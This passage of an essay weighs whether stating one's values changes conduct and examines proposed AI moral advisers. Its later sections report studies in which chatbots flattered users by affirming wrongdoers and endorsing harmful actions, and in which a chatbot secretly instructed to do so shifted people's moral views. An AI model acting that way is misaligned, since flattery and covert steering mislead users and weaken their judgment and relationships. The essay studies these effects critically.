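In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer ran a randomised trial, so that the results wouldn't depend on which students chose to study ethics. They assigned discussion groups in four large philosophy classes, with 1,143 students, to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, discussed it for one session and could watch a video. Later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained records of campus food purchases for 476 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

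This trial measured judgment and conduct in the same class, and both changed. The purchase records are good evidence because they don't rely on students' own reports, but they covered only food bought on campus. A student who skipped a burger at lunch could have eaten one in town. A follow-up by the same team with 730 students again found fewer meat purchases after a class on the subject.

Students in the class read an argument for a definite conclusion about one familiar purchase, and they could act on it at their next meal. This is quite different from asking them what they valued. It also differs from the professors' lifelong reflection, which ranged over many questions and often ended without a conclusion. The successful oath and the successful class were both specific, which suggests that people who want to behave better should move quickly from stating a value to naming a specific act.

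### Whether feeling good excuses a lapse

Stating a value could also make conduct worse. According to the theory of moral licensing, people feel freer to do something wrong after they have done a good deed or been reminded of their own goodness. Someone who has spent the morning volunteering, for example, might be more willing to leave some income off her tax return.

In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked 46 students to write a short story about themselves using positive words such as "generous", negative words such as "greedy", or neutral words. The students could then donate up to $10 to charity. On average, they gave $1.07 after using positive words, $2.71 after neutral words, and $5.30 after negative words. If this is right, an interview that ends by giving someone a flattering account of her values could be harmful.

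But Dutch researchers tried three times to reproduce the result, with larger samples, and failed each time. In 2015 the first meta-analysis of moral licensing found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. In 2019 Kuper and Bott used two methods to correct for publication bias. One reduced the average effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is close to zero.

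People sometimes follow one good deed with another because they want to be consistent, and Rokeach's and Stone's experiments depend on this wish. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) conducted two meta-analyses, the first of which included 217 effects, to find out when people balance good behaviour with bad and when they stay consistent. Researchers can explain either pattern after finding it, so the theory is useful only if it predicts which will occur.

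In the oath trial, nearly a thousand people declared that they were honest just before or shortly before they had an opportunity to cheat. If affirming one's goodness excused a lapse, they should have paid less tax than people who took no oath, but they paid slightly more (84.7% against 82.3%). They also promised to be honest in this study, which could have offset some licensing. Still, licensing cannot have been very strong, and the evidence gives more reason to expect a general statement of one's values to do nothing than to backfire.

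### The consistent bigot

Most of these researchers studied conduct that nearly everybody approves of, such as paying tax honestly or using condoms. In those cases a person who acts in line with her values also acts well, but someone whose values are bad acts badly by following them.

A landlord who thinks that people of another race matter less than people of his own, says so openly, and refuses to rent rooms to them is acting in line with his values. He is as purposeful and consistent as Raths hoped his pupils would become. He may even pass all seven of Raths's tests, since he chose his view freely after considering the alternatives, is proud of it, and acts on it year after year.

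Suppose he once let a room to a family he would normally have turned away, because their baby was ill and it was snowing. If an exercise made him notice this inconsistency, he could, like the manager with her hiring, either give up his prejudice or regret his weakness and refuse the next family.

Jonathan Bennett discussed a similar case in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he cannot, and concludes that he is wicked. If Huck had acted on the values he would have stated, Jim would have gone back to slavery. Bennett thought that people should check their principles against their sympathies, though not always follow their feelings, which can also be bad. This check requires treating sympathies as evidence, but asking Huck what he believes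 is right would reveal only his principle.

A defender of explicit values can reply that a stated value is open to criticism. If the landlord says what he believes instead of telling applicants that the room has gone, other people can examine his reasons. Some of these will probably be factual, such as a belief that these tenants do not pay their rent, which his neighbours' records may refute. He may also say that everyone deserves a fair chance, in which case he was less consistent than he seemed, and Rokeach's method could use that inconsistency. Critics can also ask whether he would accept the same rule if he belonged to the other race.

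The philosopher R. M. Hare made that last question central to moral argument, but admitted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that a fanatic could answer it without giving up his view. His example was a Nazi who sincerely agrees that he should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare thought such people were rare. If so, criticism can reach most bigots, but pointing out inconsistency won't work on the fanatic, because he is consistent. Someone has to appeal to a value he does not yet hold, or bring him to feel something for the people he harms.

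The reply is a good one, but it relies mostly on other people. When the landlord says what he believes, he gives his critics something definite to answer, but that alone does not improve him. They still need a better standard than his and some way to make him listen. If he speaks among people who share his prejudice, he will hear applause instead of objections, and Hall and colleagues' experiment suggests that he would have little trouble finding arguments for a position he believes he has taken. He might get no objections in a values clarification class either, because the method required the teacher not to judge the answers.

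## Using AI to help people reason about morality

A landlord whose friends share his prejudice will hear few objections to it. Some philosophers have proposed machines that would question people, or at least remind them of what they say they value. The three main designs date from 2015 to 2020, before language models could hold a long conversation, and differ mostly in how much of the thinking they leave to the user.

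Suppose a nurse notices at the end of a night shift that a colleague has given a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient seems fine. The colleague is a friend who was working his second shift in a row, and he begs her not to report the error. The hospital's rules require her to report it. Each design would help her in a different way.

| Design | What the nurse supplies | What the machine does | Improvement expected |
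|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Data about her body and surroundings, and a list of her values | Warns her that she is tired and may be favouring a friend | Judgment with fewer distortions |
| Adviser | The values she wants to apply, and how much each matters | Gathers facts and recommends the option that best fits those values | Judgment and conduct closer to her own values |
| Socratic partner | A first answer and her reasons for it | Questions her facts, terms and logic without recommending anything | Reasoning, and better judgment as a result |

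### A monitor that warns of bias

*Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) argues that a machine could help people overcome psychological limits that stop them from acting on their own values. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) describes the four parts of Savulescu and Maslen's system. One monitors the user's surroundings for morally relevant information, one alerts her when a situation calls for a moral decision, one tracks what she does, and one gives advice.

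The warnings are the system's distinctive feature. Savulescu and Maslen cite evidence that people who have slept too little are more likely to judge an action only by its overall consequences. After a night shift, the nurse may therefore be too quick to decide that an error which hurt nobody needs no report, and the system could suggest that she sleep before deciding. They also want it to prompt people to hide a candidate's gender from themselves before making a decision about fairness. The equivalent for the nurse would be to imagine that a colleague she dislikes had made the same error.

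Klincewicz objects that such prompts are useless for people who don't care about a bias and unnecessary for those who do. His example is John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abuse a Chinese person and could report it. John grew up among racists and does nothing. He learns from the machine that the situation involves fairness, which he sincerely claims to value, but decides that fairness does not extend to Chinese people in cases like this one.

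The objection is convincing about John but not about people who already care. The nurse may hate favouritism and still not notice that she is showing it tonight, because protecting her friend feels like kindness. A monitor can help people like her, whose values are better than their judgment in the moment, but it can do little for people with bad values.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

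*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with a more ordinary failure. Someone who cares about the environment often puts her empty cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or what happens to the rubbish in the nearest bin. An AI adviser would find out the facts, apply her principles and tell her which bin to use.

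They base the adviser on the philosophers' ideal observer, but they let the user's principles determine which facts matter. All its advice therefore has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A user without a clear moral theory could answer questions about what she considers right in various situations, and the adviser would infer her rules from the answers. Or she could choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

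Savulescu and Maslen's system gives advice too, and they say how it would calculate it. The user gives each of her values a weight from 0 to 1. For every option, the system estimates how far it upholds each value (up to 1) or compromises it (down to −1), and then adds up:

score of an option = Σ weight × effect on the value

The weights and effects in the table are invented.

| Value | Weight | Effect of reporting | Effect of staying silent |
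|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming others | 1 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Close relationships | 0.6 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Legality | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Score | | 0.62 | −0.58 |

The system recommends that the nurse report the error. But if she had given close relationships a weight of 1, not harming others 0.5 and legality 0.2, reporting would score −0.30 and silence 0.25. Anyone who has seen the list of values can guess which weights will produce the answer they want. The effects the system supplies are also partly moral judgments. Scoring the damage to the friendship at 0.8, for example, requires an assumption about whether a friend may reasonably resent being reported. And the calculation compares only the options it is given, so it could miss a better one, such as persuading the colleague to report himself.

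The system also adjusts the weights to match what the user does. If the nurse stays silent out of weakness, it will infer that she cares less about rules than she said and be more likely to recommend silence next time. The system can't tell a lapse from a change of mind, which is a long-standing problem with inferring values from behaviour.

An adviser of this kind helps a racist to be a more effective racist. In response, Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of experts program "moral filters" into it, so that it never recommends killing or stealing, for example. They accept that this will make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, and point out that users can ignore it. Filters could stop the worst requests, but they would not stop John, who only wants to do nothing.

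Their second answer is that unwelcome advice can make people reconsider. Suppose the adviser tells a self-described utilitarian that her principles require her to give half her income to charity. She might decide that large donations are a duty and give a third, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a theory that requires less. Giubilini and Savulescu count both as progress towards reflective equilibrium. But, like the manager reviewing her hiring, she can reach equilibrium just as easily by lowering her standards.

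Klincewicz would instead build a machine that argues from established moral theories, whatever the user's own values are. It would answer "should I report this?" with a yes or a no and then give reasons. He hopes it would persuade people who reject the same arguments from other people, partly because people sometimes trust machines too much. But participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment followed a chatbot's advice about as often without an argument as with one. If that is typical, the nurse might report the error or keep quiet because the machine told her to, whatever its reasons.

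### A partner that only asks questions

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that AI advisers leave people too passive. Once a user has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from them. If the adviser stopped working, she would decide no better than she did before using it. They propose instead a system modelled on Socrates, who claimed only to help others examine their own beliefs. The user answers first and makes the final decision, and nobody programs a list of values into the system.

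Suppose the nurse says she will keep quiet because nobody got hurt. The system asks how she knows that, since some effects of an overdose take hours to appear. It asks whether a patient who was in danger for a night counts as unhurt, and whether she would give the same reason for a colleague she disliked. It points out that most people expect hospitals to record such errors, and that she has been awake for twenty hours. If she decides to report her friend, it helps her do it well, perhaps by suggesting that the report mention he was working a double shift.

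Teachers used simpler programs of this type long before. One presented the case of Dax Cowart, who had suffered severe burns and wanted his doctors to stop an agonising treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. They repeatedly had to say whether the doctors should do as he wished, and the program then introduced a new perspective that might change their minds.

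Lara and Deckers want to keep the system from favouring any moral theory, but it would still be based on a view of what good reasoning looks like. It would press users for an ultimate standard that makes sense of all their judgments. The nurse might think that loyalty and patients' safety both matter and that neither derives from a more basic value. Many philosophers would agree with her, yet the system would treat this as a gap in her reasoning. Its choice of questions could also affect her decision. She will probably report if it asks only about the patient, but may not if it asks only about her friend. Teng and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to change people's moral ratings, and it did so in conversation. A machine could do the same through its choice of questions.

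People also don't always do what they judge to be right. The nurse may agree that she ought to report the error and then go home without reporting it. Lara and Deckers concede that their system cannot give users the will to act. They hope that good arguments will change people's feelings as well as their opinions, and suggest using virtual reality to show users how their choices affect people far away.

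Language models have made all three designs much easier to build. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for example, describes an adviser made from several language models, and anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot to ask questions and give no advice. But it takes experiments to find out whether such tools improve anybody.

### An AI teammate in a group discussion

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 university students to discuss whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Each student first decided alone and explained why, then had ten minutes to agree on a ranking by text chat in a group of three, and finally decided alone again. In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the others, one member was an AI system that was either supportive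 and looked for consensus (29 groups) or contrarian and questioned assumptions (33 groups).

Two trained coders classified each claim the students made as bare or reasoned. "The car should stay on course" is a bare claim. It becomes reasoned if the student adds a justification (the passengers trusted the car) or a limit (the rule should not apply near a school). A student's score is the share of their claims that were reasoned.

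| Group | Average share of reasoned claims |
|---|---|
| Supportive AI | 0.86 |
| Contrarian AI | 0.77 |
| No AI | 0.76 |

The supportive AI raised the score by about 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.18), or 0.4 standard deviations. This is a fair-sized effect, but the interval only just excludes zero. The contrarian AI made no measurable difference, though the study may have been too small to detect an effect (the margin of error runs from about −0.08 to +0.09).

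The score measures the proportion of a student's claims that are supported by reasons, not how sound the conclusions are. For example, a student who writes that the car should save its passengers because they are richer has made a reasoned claim. A student can also raise the score by leaving out unsupported claims, without giving more reasons. The study did not measure how students behaved.

The other results were mostly null. Whether students changed their decision depended mainly on their initial choice, not on the kind of group they were in. Better reasoning during the chat only weakly predicted a more complex written justification afterwards.

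The contrarian AI most resembles a Socratic partner, so its result is mildly discouraging for that design. But Jin and colleagues concealed that it was a machine, and fewer than a third of the students detected either AI. They may have taken the contrarian for a stubborn fellow student who was holding up the agreement they had ten minutes to reach. That is a very different situation from choosing to examine one's own decision with an AI.

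Other projects provide only indirect evidence that AI helps people reason better about morality. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation said it clarified their thinking, and groups that used the Habermas Machine moved closer to agreement, but people can feel clearer or agree more without reasoning better.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel haven't set it up as a Socratic partner, so they get its default behavior, which is often flattering. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51%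 of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, some of them deceitful or illegal.

The flattery can be subtle. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

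Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares those who got flattering replies with those who did not.

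| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or a neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The last row is the best guide to ordinary use. Its 10% is about half a point on a seven-point scale. People reported what they were willing to do, such as apologise or change their behaviour, so the experiments do not show how many apologies the flattery prevented.

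The experiments also don't show that flattery made people worse than they would have been without a chatbot, because every participant got either a flattering or a candid reply. Some of the difference between the groups may have arisen because candid replies made people more willing to apologise. If so, the experiments are also evidence that a chatbot can do good. A third group that received no advice would have shown how much of the difference came from harm done by flattery and how much from the benefit of candour.

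It is also unclear who ought to have apologised in the live chats, where participants discussed their own disputes, because nobody had judged those disputes. A woman who feels less need to make peace with a bullying brother, for example, may be right. The clearest evidence of harm therefore comes from the experiments in which people imagined being in disputes that the forum had already judged.

Participants trusted the flattering replies more, rated them as better and were more willing to use the model again. According to Stanford University, they also considered the flattering and candid models equally objective, and the replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. People often think machines are objective. In the five studies reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), consumers rated AI more highly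 than humans at upholding rules that somebody else had made, because they assumed that a machine has no hidden motives. The nurse might take a reminder of the reporting rule better from a machine than from a manager who is looking for someone to blame, but a company that wants her to keep using its chatbot also has a motive.

An adviser that applies the user's declared values is particularly prone to this problem because it never challenges those values. A monitor or a Socratic partner is at least meant to contradict the user, but a model that habitually flatters may do so weakly, for example by asking questions that praise the nurse's loyalty as a friend.

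Cheng's team has modified models to flatter less, and found that making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" is enough to make it more critical. But users prefer the flattering version, so a company that reduces its chatbot's flattery may lose users to one that does not. The researchers want regulation for this reason.

### A narrower outlook

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by the same team, found that the flattering replies were less likely than the candid ones to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective. This omission is a plausible explanation for the change in people's attitudes, but the analysis was exploratory and does not prove that it was the cause. Someone who has spent eight turns discussing only her own feelings has not been reminded to consider her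 sister's. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that flattery is making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

Even an AI that does not flatter might narrow a discussion. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, groups with either kind of AI teammate moved between moral themes less than all-human groups did. The researchers describe this as a more stable focus, but they also say that more movement on their measure indicates more exploration of different moral ideas, which means the AI reduced exploration by that measure. They suggest that the contrarian AI broadened the debate, mainly because students in its groups used more words about care for others. But such words were already by far the most common moral language in every kind of group, so using more of them is weak evidence of breadth.

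Giubilini and Savulescu expect different versions of their adviser to preserve a variety of moral views in society. But each user could hear fewer of them, since a Catholic with a Catholic adviser would seldom encounter a Protestant argument. They suggest the adviser could also propose alternative values. Lara and Deckers go further. Their system would explain the main positions on an issue and point out where the user departs from common opinion.

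Common opinion can be wrong. *AI Moral Enhancement* criticises proposals that treat AI as an oracle with the right answers, because they assume we already know many things we are still working out. An oracle built from the respectable opinions of 1800, for example, would have told Huckleberry Finn to turn in Jim, who had escaped from slavery.

### Loss of moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling. She argues that people learn good moral judgment through practice, and that they lose this practice when a machine makes their moral decisions for them. Myra Cheng, who led the research on flattery, began it after learning that undergraduates were using chatbots to write their breakup texts. She worries that people will lose the ability to handle difficult social situations.

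Few people miss being able to do long division by hand, because calculators are reliable and nearly always available. Losing moral judgment would matter more, because AI advice may be unavailable or wrong. A nurse may have only a few seconds at a bedside to object to a dose. She also needs her own judgment to recognise when the AI's advice is bad, and the more she relies on that advice, the less able she is to check it.

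This argument is plausible, but the experiments in this section cannot test it, because the conversations lasted minutes and a skill would take months or years to decline. A better test would be to compare the decisions long-term users make without the AI with those of people who have never used it.

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that their adviser would also teach, since its questions would help users work out what they value, and that users can still reject its recommendations. Savulescu and Maslen accepted that people might defer to such a machine instead of reflecting more deeply. Lara and Deckers designed the Socratic partner to avoid this deference. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that other scholars also want such systems to encourage reflection rather than act as authorities.

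The reply works only if people use the Socratic partner. Sharma and colleagues classified conversations with Claude and found that the users most at risk of handing over their moral judgment usually asked for a verdict and accepted it. A tired nurse who wants to go home will probably prefer an app that tells her what to do. Schools and hospitals could require the Socratic kind in training, much as a mathematics teacher bans calculators from some lessons, but people will choose for themselves at home.

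### A trial of Russell's hope

A randomised trial could test whether teaching machines our values makes people better. Researchers would recruit adults of varied religious and political views and randomly assign each to one of three arms, with a twenty-minute session every week for a month.

Participants in the AI arm would state their values and examine a real decision with a chatbot that asks questions and gives no advice. Participants in the paper arm would answer the same opening questions alone in writing. Those in the neutral arm would chat with the same model about something harmless, as in Teng and colleagues' experiment. Comparing the paper and neutral arms would test whether stating values helps at all, and comparing the AI and paper arms would test whether the chatbot adds anything. Since Russell was thinking of people who teach machines, the researchers could also tell half the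 participants in the AI and paper arms that a developer will train a model on their answers, which might make them think harder about what they say.

The researchers should monitor the chatbot for flattery, because if it mostly praised participants in the AI arm, the study would not test whether AI helps people reason about morality. They would then measure three outcomes one week and six months after the last session, when no participant has access to AI.

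To test judgment, researchers would ask participants to decide pairs of cases that differ only in a detail that should not matter, and check whether the verdicts match. For example, a nurse named Emily makes a dosing error in one case, and a nurse named Fatima makes the same error in the other. The two cases should come weeks apart and among many others, so that participants don't notice the pairing. To test reasoning, researchers would ask participants to write about a dilemma they had not seen before.

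To measure conduct fairly, the study must keep participants from knowing that anyone is watching. A separate organisation could hire them for a small online job and pay them too much, apparently by mistake, and the researchers would count how many report the error. The researchers would need an ethics committee's approval for the deception and would have to explain it to participants afterwards. Reporting an overpayment is a good test because people with very different moral views agree that it is right. A single act is a poor measure of a person, so the study should include several such tests over the six months, including one where the participant must decide whether to report somebody else's mistake.

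People with differing moral views should score the written answers without knowing who wrote them, which arm the writer was in or when they were written. If progressive raters give the AI arm higher marks than the paper arm and conservative raters give it lower ones, the chatbot has probably made people more progressive, and people will disagree about whether that is an improvement. If both groups of raters see a gain, it is much harder to dismiss as a change of politics. The raters should also guess which arm each answer came from. If they guess better than chance, perhaps because people who talk to chatbots start to write like them, the scoring was not fully blind.

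The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two arms it is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For *d* = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392, or about 390 people per arm and just under 1,200 in all. When half the people in one arm report the overpayment, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations means that about 60% do so in the other.

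In practice the trial should be larger. If the researchers make all three comparisons between arms and divide the 5% significance level equally among them, they must replace 1.96 with 2.39, which raises the required sample to about 520 per arm. If a fifth of the participants drop out before the six months end, the trial has to start with about 650 per arm, or nearly 2,000 people in total.

Even a trial with 390 people per arm may be too small to detect a change in conduct. The honesty oaths in Zickfeld and colleagues' experiment raised tax compliance by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations. If a month of reflection changed conduct by the same amount, that trial would have about one chance in four of detecting it, and the researchers would need roughly 1,940 people per arm for the usual 80% chance. If the smaller trial found no difference at all, its margin of error would be 0.14 standard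 deviations either way, so reflection could still have a larger effect than the average oath.
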